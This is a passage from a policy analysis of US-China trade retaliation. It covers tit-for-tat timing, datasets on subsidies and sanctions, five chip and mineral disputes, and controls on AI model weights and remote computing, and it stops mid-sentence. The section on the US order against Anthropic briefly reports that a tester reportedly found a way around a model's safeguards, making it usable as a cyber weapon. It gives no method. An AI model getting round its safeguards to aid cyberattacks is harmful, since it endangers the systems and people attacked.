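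This is stronger evidence of restraint than inaction usually is, because a government that does nothing after a foreign restriction may simply not have decided how to respond. Here, inaction would have let the suspension expire and the ban return three days later. The Straits Times points out that Beijing could have retaliated in this way without announcing any new restriction. Chinese officials instead acted early to keep the ban from returning.

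They had several reasons to hold back. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, told the newspaper that China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, and would respond according to how much the rule hurt Chinese companies. The harm could be large, as the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented overseas data centres would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. But the share they lose will depend on enforcement, and nobody could know it in November.

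Zhou also said that American agencies have "different practices", which implies that the rule may not have reflected the president's policy. That interpretation is generous, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Chinese officials would have had to ignore that statement to blame a hawkish agency acting alone. Bessent's Treasury is also the department that negotiates the truce.

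Xi's political calendar may have mattered more, since the Communist Party holds a leadership congress in 2027 and a trade war would be an unwelcome distraction. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University argued that China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce while retaining a "re-escalation switch". In this case the switch may also be less useful than it looks, because American gallium imports rose in 2025 while the ban was mostly in force. Restoring the ban might have annoyed Washington without hurting American factories much.

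The episode fits poorly with Rao's theory that China must carry out its threats when foreign governments ignore them, or lose credibility. On 17 November China made a conditional threat, the condition seemed to be met within two days, and by 5 December China had taken no action that either government linked to the threat. MOFCOM's wording did leave room for delay, since "insisting" could mean enforcing the rule as well as issuing it. Vague wording makes a threat easier to postpone and therefore less frightening.

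China could still retaliate. In October 2025, MOFCOM's controls came ten days after its first warning, and in June 2026, countermeasures came at least nine days after the protest. By 5 December, 18 days had passed since the warning about the November rule, longer than in either earlier case. But two cases are far too few to establish a deadline, and the January expiry dates give Beijing an obvious occasion to act.

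### Why a quick reply may be an old plan

When one government publishes a measure a few days after the other, the delay shows when it decided to publish, but is weak evidence of when officials wrote the measure or whether they would have introduced it anyway.

China's package of 4 February 2025 came three days after Trump's order, but two weeks after his threat. Its package of 4 April came within two days of the American tariff announcement and included technical definitions of seven rare earths and their products. Officials could have added the 34% tariff figure on the last day, but they almost certainly had the list of rare earths ready, just as they had most of Announcement No. 61 ready before the 50% rule gave them a reason to publish it.

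The same caution applies to Washington. The chip rule of November 2026 came four days after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia and less than two weeks after the Republicans lost the midterm elections. Both events strengthened the critics of chip sales, but officials must have been drafting the rule well before Huang resigned. It amended ten parts of BIS's regulations, and Morrison Foerster writes that lawyers generally expected some of the changes. Huang's resignation can at most explain when officials released the rule.

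The details of a measure can help show whether it was a response or was already planned. China could hardly have drafted a tariff equal to the American one, or an ownership clause issued ten days after the American 50% rule, in that form beforehand. Its controls on battery technology have no American counterpart in the same round, so Chinese officials probably already wanted them. If so, American restraint in September 2025 might have delayed those controls but not prevented them.

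Delays also depend on the instrument. A warning takes a day, a letter to a company or an addition to a list takes a little longer, and a new licensing system takes months. A government that has already drafted its measures can respond faster, so a quick reply may reflect preparation more than anger.

### Tit-for-tat, deterrence or summit preparation

In game theory, a tit-for-tat player begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. If China followed this rule, it would answer every restriction with one of similar weight and stop when Washington stopped. The tariffs of April 2025 fit this pattern very well. The company lists of June and August 2026 also fit, as does the truce, in which the two governments suspended their 50% rules until the same date. The chip restrictions of May and November 2026 do not fit, because China did not answer them.

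During the truce, China seems to have practised tit-for-tat only where the stakes were low. It answered the American measures that did its technology companies relatively little harm, and only protested against the more harmful ones. A possible reason is that a listing does Beijing almost no harm and can't bring down the truce, whereas a proportionate answer to the November rule would have to involve something like rare earths.

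Disproportionate deterrence would mean answering a restriction with something much harsher, to discourage Washington from imposing another. China's rare earth measures of April and October 2025 are the possible examples. They reached far beyond American companies, but it is harder to say whether they were disproportionate, because the US measures were also broad, with a tariff on every Chinese export and a rule covering perhaps 20,000 Chinese firms.

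It is also doubtful that China's rare earth controls deterred the United States much. Washington introduced no comparably broad chip rule for about a year after Busan, and in January 2026 it allowed sales of Nvidia's H200. Fear about rare earths could explain this, but Trump also liked selling chips. The November rule then came out while all of China's leverage was still in place, so any deterrent effect was temporary at best.

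The third possibility is that each side introduces restrictions before a summit to have something to concede there. The October 2025 controls fit this explanation closely, since they came three weeks before the Busan summit and China suspended them under the resulting truce. Euronews' *China slaps export controls on US firms ahead of Xi's Washington visit* (2026) similarly places the August countermeasures in the run-up to Xi's visit.

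A measure's timing alone is weak evidence that it was preparation for a summit, because the leaders met so often. They met in mid-May, late September and mid-November 2026. About 60% of the days between the first and last meetings fell within the eight weeks before a summit, so a measure introduced on a random day in that period would probably have looked like preparation for one.

The summit's outcome is a better test. China traded away its October 2025 controls, but the suspensions it announced in November do not cover the June and August 2026 measures, and the American chip rule brought Washington no visible concession in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) cites analysts who think Trump gained little from any of the year's three summits. If either government adopted restrictions in 2026 to use in bargaining, it has not yet traded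 most of them away.

No single strategy explains all four rounds. In 2025 China used its strongest leverage, then gave up part of it in exchange for American concessions. In 2026, when it had a truce to protect, it retaliated in small ways over the summer and then did not respond to the largest American measure. This resembles the repeated game in which a government weighs a gain today against later losses, except that China was now the side with something to lose.

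### What each side has suspended and kept

| Government | Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% rule | Suspended through 10 January 2027 |
| United States | Tariff increases covered by the truce | Relief runs to 10 January 2027 |
| United States | Chip controls, including the rule of November 2026 | In force, no expiry date |
| United States | Pentagon blacklist, including the June 2026 additions | In force, no expiry date |
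| China | October 2025 controls, including Announcement No. 61 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China | Measures against 11 firms on the Unreliable Entity List | Suspended for two months from 10 November 2026 |
| China | Measures against 16 firms on the Chinese control list | Suspended for two months from 10 November 2026 |
| China | Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
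| China | April 2025 licences for seven rare earths | In force, no expiry date |
| China | Ban on dual-use exports to the US military | In force, no expiry date |
| China | Listings of June 2026, drone controls of August 2026 | In force, no expiry date |

China listed eleven US firms on 4 April 2025, in the same package as the rare earth licences. It later suspended the measures against them, and Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) presents the extension as carrying out what negotiators agreed in September.

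The measures that both governments have suspended are mostly recent, and they have kept the older controls that matter most to their long-term plans. Washington has not offered to give up its limits on advanced chips, and Beijing has not offered to give up its licensing of heavy rare earths. A collapse of the truce would therefore add restrictions to the controls already in force, and both governments have those restrictions drafted.

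The expiry dates also let China act in two steps. If the truce ends on 10 January, the October 2025 controls return first, and Beijing has another 17 days to decide about gallium. That gap would be useful to Beijing, though it is probably an accident of how officials dated the original suspensions.

Friction continued in early December, but there was no new round of measures. On 1 December, MOFCOM objected to a US advisory about the risks of doing business in China. Trump and Xi are due to meet again later in the month at a Group of 20 summit in Florida. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) names the chip rule, the unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington as the main threats to the truce.

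Another threat is an American investigation into excess manufacturing capacity in China and elsewhere, which could lead to new tariffs. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, expects to finish it by the end of the year. People familiar with the plans told The Straits Times that the new tariffs would not raise total tariffs above the levels already agreed with China, so Washington may try to impose them without breaking the truce.

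## How often other states copy and retaliate

The restrictions Washington and Beijing have imposed on each other are a poor guide to how governments usually behave, because people remember the measures that drew retaliation. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped chip sales to most of the world, including EU members such as Poland. Governments complained, but none is known to have imposed restrictions in return before Washington dropped the rule. Databases that record thousands of measures, most of them obscure, better show how common copying and retaliation are. None covers only AI inputs, though several include chips and minerals.

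### Subsidies that follow subsidies

Evenett, Jakubik and colleagues (2024) found that governments acted more often in sectors where other governments had already acted, which they called tit-for-tat. Their paper, *The Return of Industrial Policy in Data*, introduced a database of government support and restrictions for favoured industries, which the International Monetary Fund (IMF) maintains with Global Trade Alert, a group that tracks trade measures.

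In *Industrial Policy as Market-Shaping Competition*, Martín Espejo (2026) uses an extended version to follow China, the EU and the United States from 2009 to 2024. For each subsidy, the paper checks whether another of the three had subsidised the same product, defined by a narrow customs code, in the previous 12 months. Between 2009 and 2016, one third to two thirds of subsidies followed another's in this way, depending on the pair. After 2020 the share often exceeded 60–80%. Import barriers show a similar pattern. By 2023–24, for several pairs, more than half of new barriers came within a year of a subsidy by the country they targeted.

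Much of this apparent subsidy race could be coincidence. Suppose two governments subsidise the same product at random and independently, and the first does so 0.7 times a year on average. The chance that the first acted at least once in any 12 months is 1 − e^(−0.7), or about 50%, so about half of the second government's subsidies would come within a year after one of the first's. The number of selective measures in Martín Espejo's data rose from about 1,100 a year before 2020 to nearly 1,900. The same proportional increase would raise the first government's average from 0.7 to 1.2 subsidies a year, and the share of the second's that appear to follow them from 50% to 70%, even if neither government had become more responsive.

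Global Trade Alert finds that when other governments supported low-carbon technology, the United States followed with its own support within two years at least 60% of the time. It asks what evidence would support calling this a coincidence. One test would be to compare the figure with the rate expected from random timing. Martín Espejo describes the order of events and does not claim that one subsidy caused the next.

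In *Industrial Policy Since the Great Financial Crisis*, Evenett, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) use 34,248 measures from 2009 to 2023 to estimate how the number of measures a country adds for a product depends on those other countries already have, giving more weight to large exporters. To remove some of the coincidence, they control for anything that, in a given year, affected a whole country or affected one product everywhere, such as demand for masks in a pandemic. For 2009–15 the coefficient is −0.31, so foreign measures went with fewer new ones at home. For 2017–23 it is +0.45. They interpret the change from negative to positive as a sign of tit-for-tat.

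That interpretation has two problems. First, these controls leave little to compare, because two countries face almost the same foreign measures for the same product in the same year. Their figures differ only because each leaves out the country's own measures. Second, the positive results come from periods that mix years before and after 2020, when activity jumped. When Evenett and colleagues look only at the years after 2020, the coefficient is close to zero for both rich and poorer countries. For measures that governments justify by national security or supply chains, the coefficient is positive in both periods but smaller after 2020. For intermediate goods, a category that includes chips, it disappears after 2020.

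Governments seem to target the same industries, but the data don't show that they have become quicker to respond to one another. The figures also count foreign measures whether or not they harmed the country that acted next, so they are better evidence about copying than about retaliation.

### Import duties and delayed decisions

Retaliation is easier to identify when each measure names a target. *Retaliation through Temporary Trade Barriers* (Furceri, Ostry and colleagues, 2023) studied anti-dumping duties and similar import restrictions in 25 economies from 1989 to 2019. Its data included the date of each decision and covered 1,220 product groups.

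They first measured how long each country typically took to impose a barrier after a trading partner imposed one on it. The median was 165 days for the whole sample, 100 for the EU, 81 for the United States and 63 for China. They then counted a barrier as retaliation if the country imposed it on that partner within the country's typical delay. Larger countries retaliated more, as did those with high unemployment and those whose strongest export industries had been hit. Retaliation usually spread over many industries and often didn't cover the one that the first country had protected.

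This resembles China's responding to chip controls by restricting minerals, but the average effect was small. A one-standard-deviation increase in a partner's new barriers raised the number of products a country targeted in return by about 1%.

Some of what the paper counts as retaliation must also have been under way before the foreign duty. An anti-dumping investigation takes about 12 months on average, so a Chinese duty that arrives 63 days after a foreign one probably comes from a case that began long before. Officials might still have hurried the decision or made it harsher in response. The timing of China's October 2025 rare earth controls raised the same difficulty.

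### Restrictions that spread through prices

Export restrictions can spread without any country copying a rival or retaliating. In *Food Prices and the Multiplier Effect of Trade Policy*, Giordani, Rocha and Ruta explain that when the world price of wheat rises, exporting countries restrict exports to keep bread cheap at home. Less wheat then reaches the world market, so the price rises again and other exporters impose restrictions too.

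In a simple version of their model, every country is an exporter that taxes exports by exactly enough to hold the domestic price at the most its consumers will tolerate. Let that price be $200 a tonne, and suppose a bad harvest pushes the world price to $220. A tax of $20 would be enough if the world price stayed there. But if each dollar of tax raises the world price by 50 cents, the price goes to $230, the tax has to go to $30, and so on. The process stops at

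t = (220 − 200)/(1 − 0.5) = 40.

The tax ends up twice as large as the harvest alone would have required, and importers pay $240, even though no one in the model acts out of anger.

Giordani and colleagues studied monthly data for 77 countries and 33 food products from 2008 to 2011. In that period, governments took 281 measures that push up world prices, either by restricting exports or by cutting import barriers. Governments were more likely to have such a measure in place when other countries' measures had covered more of the trade in that product a month earlier. For staple foods, each additional percentage point of trade covered was associated with a world price 1.1% to 2.8% higher.

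The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. An extra percentage point of trade covered raised the likelihood of a measure by 0.05% under one statistical model and about 0.6% under another. The data also leave out subsidies and usually don't record how strict a measure was. Because prices and policies affect each other, Giordani and colleagues used rainfall to isolate changes in price, and elections and food safety disputes to isolate changes in policy. They still found that measures spread.

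Something similar may have happened in 2026. *Industrial Policy Is Adapting to Crises, but Remains Hard to Implement Effectively* (Jakubik, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 305 measures, including export bans on energy and fertiliser, that governments attributed to the war in the Middle East in its first two months. Few of these measures can have been responses to another country's ban.

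Rising prices should be less likely to prompt export restrictions on AI chips, since voters don't notice chip prices the way they notice the price of bread. But they could prompt restrictions on minerals. If one producer of antimony stops selling, the price rises, and another government may restrict exports to protect its own factories' supply. An observer who saw other states restrict minerals after China did might wrongly conclude that they had copied Beijing.

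### Mineral restrictions are mostly about money

The OECD (2026), in its *Inventory of Export Restrictions on Critical Raw Materials*, finds that restrictions increased fivefold between 2009 and 2024. The OECD says the 80 countries it surveys produce 97% of the world's minerals and metals. The increase averages about 11% a year, but most of it came in the early 2010s, when the OECD was also starting to collect the data regularly. Restrictions grew by only 3.4% in 2023 and 0.6% in 2024.

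Great-power rivalry explains little of this. India introduced more new restrictions over the period than China, and Argentina, Vietnam and Burundi were also in the top five. In 2024, Myanmar, Sierra Leone and Nigeria introduced the most. When governments gave a reason for their new measures that year, the most common was raising revenue, at over 47%. Sierra Leone, for example, began taxing exports of germanium and titanium. A government could cite revenue to hide retaliation, but there is no obvious country that Sierra Leone would be retaliating against.

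The inventory counts every measure equally, whatever its effect. In 2024, when it shows almost no growth, China banned gallium sales to the United States. In such a count, that ban would count the same as a tax on scrap metal in the United Arab Emirates. The data also stop at the end of 2024, before China introduced licensing requirements for rare earths in April 2025. The share of trade affected is a better guide to the harm. On average, about 16% of world trade in these raw materials faced at least one restriction in 2022–24, up from 12.4% in 2009–11. For rare earths, the share was 45% in 2022–24 and was also high in 2009–11.

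Bans have become more common. According to the OECD, they made up close to a quarter of new restrictions in 2024, and licences, which can work like bans, made up another 38%. South Korea buys 21.8% of its critical raw materials from countries that restrict them, and Japan buys 18.4%. Both shares are above the world average.

Export restrictions also last longer than they used to. Martín Espejo finds that about half of those imposed by China, the EU and the United States between 2009 and 2019 were still in force a year later. For those imposed since 2020, the share exceeds 80–90%. The number of restrictions in force therefore grows even if states retaliate no more often than before.

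### Sanctions and counter-sanctions

Political scientists have studied more directly when the target of sanctions retaliates. Most use the Threats and Imposition of Economic Sanctions dataset, which covers 1945 to 2005. *Coercive Diplomacy and Economic Sanctions Reciprocity* (Peksen and Jeong, 2022) finds that targets are more likely to impose counter-sanctions if they are richer, less democratic, or more dependent on trade with the sanctioning state.

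The last condition is surprising, because a dependent state has more to lose from a trade war. But it may also have more trade to cut off, since states that import more tend to export more. China meets all three conditions in its dispute with the United States, although the data end in 2005, before China passed its new sanctions laws.

In *Sanctions, Countersanctions, and Power*, Mertens finds that about 21% of sanctions in the data come from states or coalitions weaker than their target. Mertens argues, with statistical support, that these weaker states face a higher risk of retaliation but can reduce it by first getting an international organisation to back them. Such backing makes the sanctions look more legitimate and shows the target that other members might join in. Organisations were involved in only about a quarter of cases, probably because getting their support takes time and compromise.

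States that fear retaliation often decide not to impose sanctions, and a list of sanctions can't include those decisions. One can therefore learn little from the recorded cases about how often the threat of retaliation deters sanctions. Mertens uses a statistical model that first estimates which sanctions states impose and then which ones provoke retaliation, but this depends on assumptions about sanctions that were never imposed. Famous cases also exaggerate how often states retaliate.

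### Five disputes over chips and materials

The databases can't show what officials had available and chose not to use. For that, individual disputes are more helpful.

| Dispute | First move | Response | Delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan and South Korea, 2019 | Japan tightened licensing for three chip chemicals in July and on 2 August decided to drop South Korea from its list of trusted buyers | South Korea announced on 12 August that it would drop Japan from its own list | 10 days after Japan's list decision | Both countries reversed their measures in 2023 |
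| Russia and the West, 2022 | Export controls after the invasion of Ukraine in February | Russia required permission to export noble gases to "unfriendly" countries, late May | About 3 months | Western controls remained |
| The Netherlands and China, 2025 | Dutch order giving the government power over the chipmaker Nexperia, 30 September | China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, 4 October | 4 days | China exempted civilian chips, and the Dutch suspended their order on 19 November |
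| South Africa and Taiwan, 2025 | South Africa told Taiwan to move its representative office out of Pretoria | Taiwan announced limits on chip exports, 23 September | About a year | Taiwan suspended the plan after two days |
| Japan and China, 2025–26 | Prime Minister Takaichi's remark about defending Taiwan, 7 November | China banned dual-use exports that could help Japan's military, 6 January | 2 months | China added Japanese firms to its lists in February |

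#### Japan and South Korea

Japan's controls covered hydrogen fluoride, photoresists and a type of plastic film used in displays. South Korean companies bought most of their photoresists and film from Japan. Tokyo blamed weak South Korean export controls, but its decision came months after South Korea's Supreme Court had ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans for forced labour during the Second World War. Few people in Seoul believed the ruling and the controls were unrelated.

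South Korea retaliated by closely copying Japan's measure, removing Japan from its own list of countries that get easier licensing. This did Japan little harm. Samsung and SK Hynix together make most of the world's memory chips, so South Korea could have hurt Japan much more by restricting chip exports, but it chose not to. It also complained to the World Trade Organization and paid for domestic production of the chemicals, while Japan approved enough shipments to keep the chip plants running.

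The dispute ended when a new South Korean government proposed compensating the forced labourers without money from the Japanese companies. Japan lifted the chemical controls in March 2023, South Korea dropped its WTO complaint, and by July each country had restored the other to its list of trusted trading partners.

#### Russia

Many lithography machines use neon in their lasers, and Russia was a large supplier of the raw gas. Russia's restriction could have hurt chipmakers, but they were already dealing with a more urgent loss of supply from Ukraine. Ukraine had purified about half of the world's chip-grade neon, and its two main plants shut down soon after the invasion. Manufacturers had begun to draw on stocks, recycle gas and find other suppliers before Russia acted. They had also had a warning in 2014, when neon prices jumped after Russia seized Crimea.

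Russia retaliated although it was economically much weaker than the coalition against it. Based on relative power, one would expect a weaker state not to retaliate, but Russia had already lost most of its technology trade with these countries and so had little left to protect. Its restriction did not change Western policy.

#### Nexperia

Nexperia is a chipmaker based in the Netherlands and owned by Wingtech, a Chinese company that BIS had put on the Entity List in December 2024. It makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in large numbers. The Dutch minister said Nexperia's management was endangering European supply, and used a Cold War-era law to take the power to block or reverse the company's decisions. An Amsterdam court suspended its chief executive. The Dutch state did not take ownership, though people often call this a seizure.

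The order came one day after the American 50% rule, which would have extended Wingtech's restrictions to Nexperia. Court documents showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that the chief executive would probably have to leave for the company to get an exemption. The minister denied acting under American pressure.

China's response was quick and effective because Nexperia sent most of its European-made chips to a plant in Dongguan for packaging. Within weeks Honda had cut production in North America, and other carmakers warned that they might have to do the same. China then agreed, as part of the truce between Trump and Xi, to allow shipments of the chips again. The Dutch government suspended its order about seven weeks after issuing it, though the quarrel between the company's European and Chinese managers continued.

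This is the clearest success for retaliation among the five cases. China controlled a stage of the supply chain that nobody could replace in a few weeks, and the Dutch government could give China much of what it wanted with a single decision. The case also shows that a chokepoint need not involve advanced technology.

#### Taiwan and South Africa

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips but has seldom threatened to cut off a foreign government's supply. When South Africa, which recognises Beijing, wanted to downgrade Taiwan's office in Pretoria and move it to Johannesburg, Taiwan said it would require permission for exports of 47 chip products to South Africa after 60 days. It suspended the plan two days later, saying that South Africa had asked for talks.

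The threat therefore got a response, though perhaps only a promise to meet. Taiwan risked little because it threatened a country that bought few of its chips. The episode is better evidence that Taiwan wanted to be taken seriously than that it had adopted a new strategy.

#### China and Japan

China retaliated against Japan over a statement, although Japan had not restricted anything. Beijing started with its older informal methods, advising its citizens not to travel to Japan and halting seafood imports. It used export controls only after two months. With the January ban, China also threatened foreigners who passed Chinese dual-use goods to the Japanese military, using the same kind of third-country clause it had used against the United States in December 2024. On 24 February, MOFCOM put 20 Japanese organisations on its control list and 20 more on its watchlist.

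China thus used rules it had written for its dispute with Washington against a country that had no part in starting that dispute. Once a ministry has a list, a procedure and a standard text, it can use them against another country with little work.

Japan demanded that China withdraw the ban but did not retaliate with controls on photoresists, which Chinese chip plants depend on. Takaichi did not retract the remark despite the pressure. Her party won a large majority in an election in February, so standing up to Beijing did not obviously hurt her politically.

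### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

The Anti-Coercion Instrument, an EU law in force since 27 December 2023, lets the bloc retaliate when a foreign country uses trade or investment to force a policy change on the EU or a member state. The options include tariffs, export controls, limits on services and investment, and exclusion from public contracts.

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument broadly imitates the coercing states by giving the EU powers that the United States and China already had. Its closest model is probably Section 301 of the US Trade Act. Unlike the EU's older blocking statute, the instrument lets the EU retaliate against the coercing country.

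The European Commission promised the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument in 2021, after the United States threatened France with tariffs over its tax on digital companies. Late that year, China stopped most trade with Lithuania for allowing a "Taiwanese" office in Vilnius, and pressed companies elsewhere in Europe to drop Lithuanian parts. People often trace the instrument to this dispute, but officials were already writing the law, and China's behaviour strengthened the case for it.

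The Commission presents the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument mainly as a deterrent, which would work best if the EU never had to use it. The EU did not use it in the first two years, even when American tariffs and Chinese rare earth licences hurt its industry in 2025. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries over Greenland. President Macron of France wanted to activate the instrument, but Trump withdrew the threat first. It is unclear how much the law contributed to his decision, because stock markets had also fallen and the EU had ordinary retaliatory tariffs ready.

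The main weakness of the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument is that it is slow. The Commission has about four months to investigate, and member states then have about two more to decide, by a qualified majority, whether coercion has taken place. The EU must also try to negotiate. China, by comparison, answered the Dutch in four days. In the repeated game, with a patience of δ = 0.9 and retaliation that reduces the attacker's payoff by 4 in every later period, an attacker expects to lose 36. If the retaliation starts three periods late, the expected loss falls to about 26, and the attacker may well expect a deal before the retaliation begins.

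The slow procedure has a benefit if Mertens is right about international organisations. A decision that most of the 27 EU members have approved looks less like one country's grudge. It also threatens the other side with a dispute against all of them, which Lithuania could not have done alone.

### What Washington has borrowed from Beijing

*The Shifting Landscape of U.S.-China Economic Relations* (Luck and Gray, 2025) describes China and the United States as moving in opposite directions, with China turning its restrictions into law while U.S. policy becomes more improvised and discretionary. China's laws resemble American ones, and the United States has started doing things that Americans used to associate with China.

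The US government now owns parts of companies it considers strategic. In July 2025 the Pentagon took a stake in MP Materials and gave it a price guarantee. A month later the government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, mostly by converting grants it had already promised. China has taken stakes in its own chipmakers through a national fund since 2014.

Washington also began charging for export licences. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in return for licences. The H200 is routed through the United States, where it incurs the 25% tariff, probably because the American constitution forbids taxes on exports. A company in this position has to bargain with political leaders over terms that no published rule sets out, as foreign companies in China have long had to do.

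Subsidy data show that China and the United States have come to support more similar industries. According to Martín Espejo, more than four fifths of China's subsidies went to strategic technologies in 2009–16, compared with about a third of American subsidies. By 2020–22 the American share had risen to about three quarters. In a later briefing, Martín Espejo (2026) describes the United States and the EU as latecomers to sectors that China had supported for more than a decade.

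Even when states support the same industry, they may use different instruments. China gives 93–97% of its subsidies as grants or support in kind, while the United States also relies on tax credits and attaches more conditions. Most of these tools also have American precedents. The US government took a large stake in General Motors in 2009 and bought minerals at guaranteed prices in the early Cold War. The MP Materials price floor is a response to China's power over the market, and China itself does not need such a contract.

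Imitation is therefore a weaker explanation here than for China's rules on goods made abroad, which had few models other than the American ones. More likely, China's success made old American methods respectable again. Trump's liking for deals explains the discretionary deals at least as much as China's example does.

Smaller countries may also be starting to model their laws on China's. Luck and Gray mention Chinese influence on Vietnam's cybersecurity law and Uzbekistan's data protection law. Neither law is an export control, but a government that borrows one kind of Chinese security law might later borrow another.

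### When states hit back

A state is more likely to retaliate when it is large and controls something the other side can't replace quickly. China met both conditions when it responded to the Dutch order. Most of the countries that the Diffusion Rule would have capped had no comparable leverage over the United States, so it made more sense for them to complain or negotiate for better terms.

States with leverage don't always retaliate. South Korea in 2019 and Japan in 2026 both controlled materials or chips that the other side badly needed, but neither withheld them. Their own companies would have lost customers, and both governments rely on the United States for defence, which gave them a reason to avoid a wider fight. The EU also held back in 2025 when Chinese licensing stopped European production lines. It asked for faster approvals, perhaps because the obvious way to retaliate was to withhold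 ASML's machines, which would have been very damaging to the EU itself.

Governments that want to retaliate but still value the relationship tend to choose formal measures that disrupt little trade. South Korea's list, roughly like China's blacklisting of American defence firms, showed the public that the government had responded but left the important trade alone. Russia, by contrast, has little reason for restraint because it has already lost the trade.

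States also seem more likely to retaliate when a restriction singles them out. South Korea and China each responded to a measure aimed at them or at a company their citizens owned. When a restriction covers many countries, each can hope that another will lead the resistance, and may be able to get an exemption.

Retaliation ended soonest where one official decision could settle the dispute. The Dutch minister could suspend an order, and Taiwan could withdraw a rule that had not yet taken effect. Japan and South Korea took almost four years to end theirs, because their licensing dispute was tied to a much older one about forced labour.

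## Controls on models, algorithms and remote computing

Several newer controls cover TikTok's recommendation algorithm, the weights of AI models, access to models over the internet, and computing power that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia. Unlike neon, magnets and memory chips, none of these has to be shipped across a border. Controls on them are harder to enforce than controls on physical goods, but another government can copy them more easily, at least in its written rules.

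### Copies and switches

The R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, because inspectors track goods by serial number. A model's weights have no serial number, and even a large model's weights can fit on a portable drive. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, which would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice the theft.

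*Sovereign by necessity?* compares this with the American controls on strong encryption in the 1990s. The US government classified encryption as a munition, but the methods spread through academic papers and free software, and by 2000 the government had lifted most of the restrictions.

The comparison fits published weights well but secret ones badly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their best models on servers they control, and customers send requests over the internet. A company can cut off a customer within seconds, which nobody can do with a chip that has already shipped, but it has trouble knowing who the customer is.

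Customers can also use distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one without seeing its weights. American officials accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 this way. China's Ministry of Commerce denied it and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

A government can order any AI company on its territory to stop serving foreigners, and it doesn't need a mine, a refinery or a customs service to do so. But the order gives it leverage only if foreigners have no good alternative to that company, and few governments host such a company.

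### The American control on weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added model weights to the American control list for the first time, as entry 4E091. It covered closed models, whose developers had not published the weights, if training took more than 10^26 calculations. As Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain, it also covered some weights produced abroad. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, needed no licence.

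That exemption let a developer avoid the control by releasing the model publicly. It was still a sensible choice, because requiring a licence for a file already on thousands of computers would achieve nothing.

The American government never enforced its control-list entry for model weights, and the chip rule of November 2026 deleted it. By then, the Commerce Department had already controlled two models without relying on the entry.

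### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, the kind BIS had used to stop exports of chip software in 2025. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it could export, re-export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by midnight Anthropic had switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans, because it could not sort its users by nationality.

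The two sides disagree about what prompted the order, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made the model usable as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow bypass that revealed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

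The letter cited a section of the 2018 export control statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. It also cited a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

Neither ground clearly supports such a broad order. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter also covered Canadians and Germans. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that such letters usually deal with specific customers, and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export if they don't receive its code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS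 power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that power.

Rozenshtein considers the government's case at least plausible. Weights are the easiest part of a model to treat as controlled technology, but Anthropic's ordinary customers never receive them. The government could argue instead that some answers, such as working code for a cyberattack, are controlled technology. A ban on all foreign use would then make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down.

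In a second letter on 26 June, the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to the letter, as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. The requirement lasted 18 days, and lifting it did not settle whether using a model from abroad counts as an export.

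The result is a little short of the "de facto licensing regime" for American models that Tech Policy Press describes, since the government has published no criteria and the 2 June executive order on pre-release reviews set up a voluntary scheme. But on the day of the second letter, another American developer said it was limiting a new model to trusted partners at the government's request. A company that has seen a competitor lose its main product in one evening will probably not treat such requests as optional.

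### What the November 2026 rule requires

Before November 2026, a Malaysian data centre could buy advanced American chips and rent them to a Chinese company that was not allowed to import them. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts exports of the chips, and does not fully reverse the bureau's old opinions on cloud computing. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that will provide "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

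Morrison Foerster put the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. An H200 scores roughly 16,000 on this measure of speed, so the threshold is

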